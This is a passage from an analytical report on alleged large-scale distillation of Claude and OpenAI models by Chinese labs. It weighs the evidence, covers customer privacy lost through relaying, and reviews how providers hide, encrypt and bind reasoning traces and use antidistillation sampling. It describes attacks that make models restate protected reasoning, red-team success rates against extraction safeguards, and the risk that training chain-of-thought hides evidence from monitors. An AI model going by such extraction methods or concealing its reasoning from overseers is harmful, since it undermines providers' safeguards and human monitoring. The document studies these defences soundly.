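| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | SenseTime | Not given | No count | Transcripts bought from data vendors | As above |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | No count | Conversations passing through its own proxy reseller | Hidden ownership; the service sells only US models |
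| NSA, CISA and FBI, Sept. 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | Since late 2024 | "Millions" | Reasoning, coding, agents, writing and more | Models and skills listed, evidence not described |
| OpenAI, Sept. 2026 | Moonshot, for the "core cluster" | July 1–28, 2026 | 16,000 prompts on July 24 and 25 | Protected reasoning | None published |

The two Alibaba counts cannot be added, because the periods overlap from May 1 to June 5. If the traffic in the June letter was spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges also fall inside the September period, and the combined total is about 157 million, not 180 million. That would leave about 128 million exchanges for the eight weeks after June 5, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic or Anthropic's June count missed much of it.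 The 2.3 million average is consistent with the peak Anthropic reports, nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 requests per account.

The counts also measure different things. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help with model architecture research and build environments for reinforcement learning, and some of Moonshot's traffic was ordinary customer service. An exchange may therefore have produced one training example, a grade, a piece of software or nothing useful. OpenAI's 16,000 prompts are far fewer than Alibaba's millions, but they cover only two days and were aimed at reasoning traces. A thousand good traces were enough to improve s1.

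### Customers whose requests went to Claude

Some of the conversations used in these campaigns came from people who had never tried to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and it saved at least part of the traffic for training. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who reached its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models and later ran the saved conversations through Claude to make training data.

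This appeals to a lab because good prompts are scarce, as Lambert says, and paying customers supply realistic ones all day. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect such prompts, since most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic is guessing at the motive from the timing, and a company may also extend a free trial because it is popular.

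The customers lost privacy as a result. They thought they were dealing with one company, but their material also went to Anthropic through resellers' accounts. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working passwords belonging to several Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed working credentials for a Russian government database, along with the strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's main AI program. Xiaomi's traffic included names, contact details and corporate data from hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages.

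Anthropic found no sign of Americans' data in the Xiaomi traffic, though the traffic passed through routing services that Americans and Europeans commonly use. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot ever told its customers. Anthropic's investigators must have examined these conversations to describe them, so the same people lost some privacy again when Anthropic investigated and published its findings.

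Relaying also makes the labs' products harder to judge. Anyone who rated Kimi through Moonshot's own service during those ten days may have been rating Claude. But Kimi's weights are public, so a tester can run the model on other hardware to be sure which model produced the answers.

### What outsiders can check

No outsider can check any of the counts. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the companies, labels them "provider-reported allegations". Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it only listed the kinds of evidence it had: matching IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure, and confirmation from unnamed industry partners. OpenAI gave no grounds for linking July's campaign to Moonshot, and when Johnson asked for more, it declined "for security reasons". It may well have a good reason, since a copier who learns which traces gave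 it away will avoid leaving them next time, but outsiders still can't verify the link.

Even if every stated fact is true, some of the claims are better supported than others. Metadata that leads to individual researchers at DeepSeek is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets. The evidence that MiniMax set up a proxy reseller to harvest conversations is much more circumstantial. Anthropic infers that purpose from the reseller's hidden ownership and from its selling only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a reseller in China has an ordinary commercial reason to sell only American models, because its customers can easily buy Chinese models elsewhere but not American ones.

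When labs use shared resellers, identifying an account is not enough to identify the lab behind a particular request. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool were also carrying requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February it described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' traffic. This uncertainty matters more for a small total such as Xiaomi's than for one as large as Alibaba's.

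OpenAI and Anthropic both say, each based on its own traffic, that Moonshot was extracting reasoning traces from their models in July 2026. Their agreement lends the claim some support, but the accusations are not fully independent, because the US companies share information about copying with one another and with the government, and they compete with the labs they accuse. The agencies' advisory may also be based partly on the same company data.

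The accused companies have either answered in general terms or not answered. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they accepted that text scraped from the web would contain some AI output. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Moonshot did not comment. Alibaba did not respond to the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the newspaper's report by Chen and Zhang (2026), relies instead on Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian says distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick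 away the ladder". Neither claim is relevant to whether Alibaba opened the accounts.

No one who replied disputed a particular account, date or number. Silence doesn't prove guilt, since a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say nothing. Still, it is reasonable to believe that the named labs collected Claude's outputs on a large scale and against Anthropic's rules, and to treat the exact totals as one party's estimates.

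### Errors in the government's advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have bought answers from either model during that period.

The problem extends beyond those two. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, came out in February 2025, and Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 came later. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were on sale when R1 first appeared.

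The agencies may have attached the wrong dates to a true account of later versions, since DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the same names, including R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.2 late that year. If so, the list provides almost no evidence of how DeepSeek made the original R1, the model that started the dispute.

The section on Moonshot also has problems. It lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights under a permissive license. The agencies also write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month says only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which failed. The agencies may have had another source, such as a cloud company that also sells Claude. Even so, three security agencies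 signed a document with mistakes an editor could have caught, so its claims that are harder to check deserve less trust, including the claim that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness".

### How much text the exchanges contain

If the totals are roughly right, the labs had far more text than they needed for fine-tuning. The number of tokens depends on the assumed length of each exchange. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. That may overstate the amount of new text, because when a model works as an agent, each request usually includes the conversation so far, so the same passages are counted repeatedly. Read literally, the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests something like 1,000 tokens per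 exchange. The examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models averaged 5,355 tokens, which is between the two estimates.

For Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, these assumptions give:

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Multiple of DeepSeek's 4.3-billion-token set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 trillion | 35 |
| 5,355 | 0.81 trillion | 190 |
| 9,400 | 1.4 trillion | 330 |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 880 |

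Even the lowest figure is 15 times the size of OpenThoughts 3. The highest is about a quarter of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so at that length Alibaba would have had enough for a noticeable part of pre-training too.

Most of Alibaba's exchanges were probably unusable, because a copier has to discard failures, duplicates and exchanges spent on other work. But if Alibaba kept only one in a hundred, it would still have 1.5 million examples, nearly twice the 804,745 that DeepSeek used. In Zhipu's smaller operation, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days that passed through the step for cleaning up Claude's reasoning traces. That is close to the size of DeepSeek's whole set, although some of those exchanges may have dealt with the same trace twice.

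CNAS overstates the February figures when it writes that the tokens, "even divided among the three" accused labs, exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. It uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that data, while DeepSeek's own figures give 4.3 billion. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times Epoch's estimate, or about one order of magnitude more. The shares were also far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens by Lambert's method, less than it had used for R1. On that evidence DeepSeek was a minor copier in February, but Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July would make it a major one.

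### Whether copying explains Chinese progress

A large amount of training text shows that copying could have mattered. The NSA, CISA and FBI go much further and call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that doesn't establish their conclusion, because a lab can collect a great deal of text for one stage of training and still owe most of its results to its base model, its engineers and its own reinforcement learning. The agencies also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure was only ever for the chip time of V3's final training, and it also leaves out failed experiments and salaries.

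CNAS offers a better argument. The accused companies are competent, rich and in a fierce market, so copying would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it gained them little. This is persuasive up to a point, but stolen cards and API keys keep the cost of copying down, so even a small gain could justify it. CNAS adds that China has few firms selling expert-written data and training environments, which suggests that its labs get these from somewhere else. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Such remarks indicate what insiders believe, but not how far behind the labs would be without the shortcuts.

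The direct test of how much a Chinese lab gained from copying would be to train its model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS explains that analysts don't have the base model or the two sets of data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic says its own experiments found a significant gain from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it hasn't published the size of the gain or which models it used. In its February post, Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models and presents this as a reason to keep restricting chip exports, a policy it has long supported.

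Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents from Chinese institutions and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne published the findings in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper, written partly by the delivery company Meituan, describes using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

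Papers and patents are the best evidence in this dispute in one respect, because the people doing the copying described it publicly. They confirm that training on the outputs of American models is routine in China, but the work they describe is rather different from what the agencies allege. The researchers published their methods under their own names, used thousands of examples compared with the millions of exchanges Anthropic counts, and often aimed to build small models for narrow tasks. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to get AI into factories, and Reuters found none that told companies to distill American models. Papers and patents are unlikely to mention a covert campaign, however, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that any such campaign was small.

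The same article contains the most direct disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none gave a figure. The second account fits better with DeepSeek's public results, because R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without any traces to imitate. It also fits Lambert's view that the benefit comes mainly in fine-tuning. Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US to sanction the copiers, accept that the labs make genuine advances and that the size of the gain from distillation is "unclear and disputed".

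Benchmarks haven't settled the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. Copying could produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but so could a decision to devote scarce computing power to skills that sell. CNAS concedes that outsiders can't tell the two apart.

The timing of the copying is a little more informative, and it counts somewhat against the view that distillation is the core of Chinese AI. SCSP charts the gap between the best US and Chinese models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP's later comparison puts Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. The earliest copying the agencies can date began in late 2024, so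 most of the narrowing came before the campaigns they describe, and the gap grew during the first year of those campaigns. However, Chinese labs may have copied earlier without anyone noticing, and they might have fallen further behind in 2025 without copying.

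## Choosing how much reasoning to show and protecting the rest

A reasoning model writes a trace whether or not anyone reads it, so the provider has to decide how much of it to show. It can return the full trace with the answer, return a summary of the trace, return only the answer, or show the full trace only to approved customers. This choice is hard because someone trying to copy the model through an ordinary account sees the same output as an honest customer.

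### What users and copiers get

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) say in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that full traces help people follow, check and learn from a model's work, and that brief summaries take much of this away. Suppose a company asks a model to total a year of foreign invoices in dollars. The full trace might show that the model found no exchange rate for March and used February's, which an accountant could correct. A summary might show only that the model converted the invoices. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge customers for reasoning tokens whether or not they display them.

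The full trace is also the best training text a copier can get, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it a prime target. A summary reveals much less. A 300-token summary would be about 6% as long as the average training example for R1's student models. It would probably keep the plan and the result but omit the false starts and the checking. These omitted parts may be among the most useful to a student model, given that s1 improved when trained on traces of which nearly half ended in a wrong answer.

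Returning only the answer gives the copier even less, but the answer can also contain a good deal of reasoning. People ask models for proofs, worked solutions and explanations of why a program fails, and a provider that refused to supply them would have little to sell. A provider that hides the trace therefore still sells step-by-step text that its model wrote for the reader.

Giving approved customers full traces would serve those who need them most, such as a bank that has to reconstruct why an agent made a payment. But other parties can get hold of customers' transcripts. The logs that SenseTime allegedly bought may have come from honest users, and if they had included full traces, SenseTime would have had those too. A provider therefore has some reason to hide reasoning even from customers it trusts, unless it also controls how they store it.

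### How the leading companies settled on summaries

OpenAI made the first prominent decision about how much reasoning to show in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model, and chose to hide the raw chain of thought. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. ChatGPT showed a summary written by a model, while the API returned no reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and said it had tried to teach o1 to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. Some users who tried to find out more about the hidden reasoning received emails warning them to stop.

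OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning traces for signs of bad behavior, such as a plan to manipulate the user. If it trained the model to keep its traces polite and within its content rules, the model might learn to leave the evidence out. OpenAI therefore did not train the traces this way, and it did not want customers to see the offensive or dangerous text they might contain. Monitoring is a good reason to avoid that training but a weaker reason to hide the traces, because a company can publish them with a warning. Keeping rivals from training on the traces is a more direct reason to hide them.

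DeepSeek made the opposite choice in January 2025 and showed R1's entire reasoning trace. Its app displayed the trace, its API returned it as text, and anyone who ran the public weights could read every token. Users liked watching the model work. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a more detailed view of its own models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, said in the same online Q&A that showing everything would lead to "competitive distillation", but that power users wanted it. In February OpenAI gave users of o3-mini a fuller display, but it was still a rewritten version of the reasoning, edited to remove unsafe content and simplify complicated ideas.

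R1 also gives some support to OpenAI's worry about polishing. DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its trace in one language so that people could read it. This mildly shaped the reasoning to suit readers, and DeepSeek's paper reports that it slightly lowered performance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking, apart from occasional passages that Anthropic's safety systems flagged and encrypted. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, explains that the model can still use these passages in preparing its reply. Three months after that release, Anthropic began encrypting the whole trace. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text.

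The switch was only partial at first. Anthropic said at Claude 4's launch that a smaller model condensed only the long traces, about 5% of the total, because most were short enough to display in full. But the long traces probably came from the hardest problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues had deliberately favored long traces when they chose their thousand training examples. Anthropic also invited customers who needed raw traces to ask its sales team for access, the clearest example of the approved-customer option.

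That team had taken its traces from Google's Gemini. Google switched to summaries in May 2025, the same month as Anthropic, giving developers headings and key details instead of the raw text. When xAI launched Grok 3 that February, Elon Musk said the company was obscuring some of the model's thoughts to prevent copying. Within about eight months of o1's release, four US developers of closed models had decided to withhold at least part of the trace, though DeepSeek had shown that users valued it.

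The table sets out what developers' documentation and public statements describe. The rows for Google, xAI and the open-weight models reflect 2025 versions.

| Developer and models | What an ordinary user sees | How reasoning gets to the next turn | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Summary | Protected, tied to the conversation | Nov. 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude | Summary since Claude 4 | Encrypted block; newest models tie it to the conversation and account | 2026 |
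| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Summary, if the developer requests one | Encrypted "thought signature" | 2025 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | No trace through the API | Encrypted, if the developer requests it | 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, Kimi K2 Thinking | Full trace | Plain text, where the model reuses it | 2025 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Full trace | Plain text, where the model reuses it | 2025 |

Providers of open-weight models can't hide the reasoning trace, because whoever runs the weights produces it on their own computer. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, makes it a little easier to separate the company's motives for hiding reasoning. OpenAI lets developers read gpt-oss's full reasoning but advises them not to show it directly to end users, since it may contain false or harmful material. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its strongest models from developers too, and concern about what end users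 might read doesn't explain that.

### Exact traces against summaries

Hiding the trace protects a provider only if a copier learns less from the summary than from the trace. The most direct test by a provider is OpenAI's November 2026 experiment, described earlier. OpenAI fine-tuned one student on exact traces of coding and defensive security work and another on summaries, then gave both a little RL. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the student trained on summaries also learned from the final answers, so it had everything a user normally sees.

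The table shows the advantage of training on exact traces over summaries, in percentage points, with the largest reasoning allowance. The last column shows how much RL improved the student trained on summaries.

| Test | Advantage of traces before RL | Advantage after RL | Gain from RL for the summary student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 6.4 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 11.8 | 7.8 | 29.1 |

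After RL, the student trained on traces scored 37% higher on ExploitBench and 25% higher on SEC-bench Pro than the student trained on summaries. But RL mattered more than the choice of text. On both tests, a copier who had only summaries and then ran RL would have beaten one who had the exact traces but did not run RL.

The result also depends on how long the students may think. When both had only a small allowance, the summary student did better on ExploitBench after RL. One plausible explanation is that a student trained on long traces writes long traces and uses up its allowance before finishing. The exact traces might therefore be of little value to a company that wants to sell a cheap, quick chatbot. An attacker can let the model run for as long as it takes to break into a computer system, so the results at the largest allowance are more relevant to OpenAI's safety argument.

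Neither student was trained on answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the summary would slow a copier down. If the students learned mostly from the answers, showing summaries would add almost no risk, but if they learned mostly from the summaries, a provider worried about copying would have reason to drop them. Full traces also contain far more text than summaries, and part of their advantage may come from quantity. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI plans further tests with other students and other training procedures.

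An academic paper from two months earlier is less encouraging for providers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) argues that researchers usually test a defense immediately after distillation, whereas a real copier would continue training with RL. When the team added RL, data that anyone could easily get from current APIs improved students' reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defense probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

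OpenAI's design answers their main objection, since OpenAI tested the students again after RL and still found a gap. But the relative gap shrank on both tests. On ExploitBench it fell from 46% to 37%. On SEC-bench Pro, the trace student scored nearly nine times as high as the other student before RL and a quarter higher afterward. OpenAI called its RL lightweight. With more RL, the students might have ended up level, as Javaheri and colleagues found, or the gap might have persisted on security tasks, where a trace records many small decisions that a summary leaves out. The two experiments don't settle this because they used different data and tested different skills.

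If Javaheri and colleagues are right about well-funded copiers, replacing reasoning traces with summaries deprives every customer of useful information and delays only the copiers who can't afford much RL. It would barely slow labs such as DeepSeek, which have large RL programs.

### Carrying reasoning between turns

A provider that hides its traces can't simply delete them after each reply, because the model needs them for later replies. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation each time, and the model reads it from the beginning.

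This matters most for agents. Take a program that asks a model to repair a failing test in some software:

1. The model reasons for a while, suspects that two files write dates differently, and asks to open one of them. Its reply ends there, because only the customer's program can open the file.
2. The program opens the file and sends a new request containing the conversation so far and the contents of the file.
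3. The model reads everything and continues.

If the reasoning from step 1 is missing, the record shows that the model requested a file but not why. The model has to work out its hypothesis again, at the customer's expense, or it may take a different approach. In a task with two hundred such steps, the waste adds up quickly.

The provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, and OpenAI offers this. But some customers don't allow a provider to store their data. Encryption lets the customer hold the reasoning instead, without being able to read it. The API returns the trace as an encrypted block, the customer's software sends the block back with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it for the model.

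A signature is a short code that the server computes from a text with a secret key so that it can later detect whether anybody has altered the text. Anthropic's 2025 documentation *Extended thinking* gives an example of a readable thinking block with a signature. A customer could read that block but couldn't rewrite it and pass off the result as Claude's reasoning. AWS explains that with Claude 4, the signature field also came to hold the full text of the thinking, in encrypted form. Customers have to return such blocks complete and unmodified.

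Encryption keeps people from reading the reasoning block in transit, but the model has to read it and can repeat what it reads. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) publicized work by outsiders who had recovered protected reasoning from the models of leading US providers. Providers have since focused on restricting when a model will read an old block and on stopping it from restating the contents.

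### Tying reasoning to its conversation

An honest customer sends a block back to continue the conversation that produced it, so the provider can refuse to use the block for anything else without harming most customers. A server can check that the block has come back in the same conversation without storing that conversation. It computes a short fingerprint of all the preceding text when it creates the block, and again when the block returns. Changing even one character of that text produces a different fingerprint.

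OpenAI introduced such a link with GPT-6.2. If a developer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older model families with weaker protection can also no longer read newer models' reasoning. Anthropic calls its version "preserved thinking". *Preserved thinking*, its help article, says developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier context, but distillation campaigns commonly do it too. Anthropic's API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and messages. If they don't match, it returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead, and Claude then answers without them.

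Anthropic introduced the rule in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1 and on Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers everyone. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

Developers of other software may have to rebuild part of it. Long conversations eventually exceed what a model can read, so many programs replace old messages with a summary. Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason developers will have to adapt. Other programs insert reminders among earlier messages or change the set of tools partway through. 日本時事新聞 mentions programs that shorten the results of earlier tool calls, which has the same effect at OpenAI. Both companies advise developers to add only to the end of a conversation,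 and both offer tools for condensing it. Anthropic is also testing a way to add and remove tools mid-conversation.

Dropping the blocks keeps a program running, but the model has to redo its reasoning. This uses more tokens, raises bills, lengthens waits and sometimes produces worse answers, and Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. Developers who adapt by only adding to the end of a conversation get cheaper and faster responses, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged text.

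Some other restrictions limit who may read a block. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic says it does this so that a leaked transcript doesn't expose any private information in the hidden reasoning, and so that a banned distiller can't easily move harvested transcripts to a new account.

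Models also differ in which thinking blocks they can read. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's, so if a developer switches from Fable to the cheaper Opus halfway through a task, Opus continues without Fable's reasoning. The API doesn't charge for the blocks it leaves out, and Fable can read them again if the developer switches back. When a Claude model refuses a request and another takes over, the replacement can't read the first model's thinking either. Customers who move to a competitor's model can take the visible conversation with them but not the reasoning they paid for. DeepSeek's users have the reasoning text and can use it however they like.

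These arrangements can fail when separate computer systems apply different tests of what is valid. Anthropic's January incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), describes signature errors that affected customers who moved conversations between Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's own platforms. Until engineers fixed the problem, Anthropic advised customers not to mix platforms.

Hiding the reasoning also makes privacy harder to manage. If a customer's password ends up in a conversation and the developer deletes it, the hidden reasoning may still repeat it, and the developer can't check. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove every thinking block after the point where the secret first appears. This protects the customer's data but discards all of that reasoning, most of which probably had nothing to do with the password.

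### Stopping a model from restating its reasoning

Tying a block to its conversation doesn't help if the model recites its reasoning when asked, so both companies try to catch the request or the reply.

OpenAI starts by training the model to recognize and decline attempts similar to attacks that have succeeded, which it collects from its own testing and from outside researchers. The training also includes ordinary requests for explanation, which the model should still answer. The distinction is difficult because "explain how you got this" is one of the most useful things a customer can ask, and a good explanation contains much of the same information as the trace. The model is meant to write a new explanation for the reader instead of copying out the trace.

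Classifiers provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. One examines the incoming request for signs of an extraction attempt, and another examines what the model is about to send. OpenAI's output classifier checks both the answer's text and the values the model passes to external tools, since reasoning can leak through either.

OpenAI measured the result by setting six AI models to attack its own. The attackers could change their approach according to the replies, and they saw only what an outside user would see. The figures are average success rates across the six:

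| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, launch safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with safeguards that failed in more than half of the attempts to extract earlier reasoning, even though the release came after the July extraction campaign and the research published in August. It has since begun adding some of the improvements to that model.

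How much the lower success rate hinders copying depends on how much text the copier needs. If each successful attempt produced one usable trace, collecting a thousand, the number that improved s1, would take about 1,850 attempts at the old rate and 500,000 at the new rate of 0.2%. Collecting the 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek used would take 300 million attempts at the new rate. Even if each attempt took a single request, that is about twice the traffic Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months, and an attacker who adapts to the replies usually needs several requests per attempt. At the new rate, collecting a small, well-chosen set is still conceivable, but collecting a large one looks impractical.

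That calculation assumes that the average applies to everyone, which may not be true. A copier who finds one approach that works will reuse it until it stops working, so the success of the best attack matters more than the average. The test covers only approaches that six AI attackers thought of, and people with months to work may think of others. OpenAI recommends that developers save every successful attack and retry it whenever the safeguards change, which helps keep old attacks from working again but doesn't protect against new ones.

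The comparison also doesn't show which measure caused the difference. The two columns differ in model generation as well as safeguards, and the new safeguards include training, classifiers and the link to the conversation. Another developer couldn't tell from these numbers which safeguard to build first.

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence suggesting that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. 日本時事新聞 adds that these methods include a two-stage classifier and that the figure concerns reasoning extracted through Anthropic's own platform. The figure describes real copiers, which is an advantage over a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. The range is also wide. Zhipu passed 770,609 exchanges through its trace-cleaning step in ten days, and if those had all been separate traces, a 90% cut would have left about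 77,000 and a 99% cut about 7,700. Both are well above s1's thousand traces and far below DeepSeek's set.

These safeguards also block some honest customers, and a provider can always reduce extraction by refusing more requests. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it charges for requests that it blocks. OpenAI's November report gives no such rate, according to 日本時事新聞. Without one, customers can't tell how many ordinary requests for an explanation GPT-6.2 refuses to keep extraction at 0.2%.

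## Changing outputs so that they teach a copier less

Even when a provider hides its model's reasoning, a copier can train on the answers. Antidistillation methods change a model's text so that people can still use it but a student model learns less from it. If such a method worked well, a provider could go back to showing full reasoning traces. Researchers have found several ways to weaken student models, but most of these methods also make the text worse for readers, and a copier that chooses its training data carefully can undo much of the effect on its student.

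### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the method that most later work builds on or tries to beat. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) acts at the moment when the teacher picks its next token. The teacher gives every possible token a probability, as usual. ADS adds a second score, which estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, and then draws a token from the combined scores:

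$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\hat\Delta$ is the harm score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much quality the provider gives up for protection, and when $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher generates text normally.

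Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their harm scores are 0, 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, ADS multiplies each probability by $e^{0.5\hat\Delta}$ to get 0.60, 0.49 and 0.27, then divides each by their total to get new probabilities of about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The first token is still the most likely, but the most harmful one is now chosen about twice as often. If the teacher had been nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.007 and 0.003, the same harm scores would only have lowered the first to 0.98. ADS therefore mostly changes the text where the teacher has several plausible ways to continue, which helps explain how a disturbed trace can still reach the right answer.

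Calculating the harm score is the difficult part. The provider doesn't know what student the copier will train, so it uses a proxy student, a smaller model of its own with weights $\theta_P$. It measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a set of problems that it wants to protect. The ideal harm score for a token is the change in that loss after the proxy takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, on the token:

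$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

A positive value means that the token made the proxy worse. But calculating this directly would take a separate training step and a separate test for each of tens of thousands of tokens, every time the teacher wrote one. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For very small steps, the change in loss is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one for the token and one for the loss. The provider can estimate that product for all tokens at once by moving the proxy slightly in the direction that raises its loss:

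$$\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

In practice, the provider keeps two copies of the proxy, one normal and one slightly damaged. If a token is more likely under the damaged copy than the normal one, training on that token would push a student toward the damage. Generating each token takes one run of the teacher and two of the proxy.

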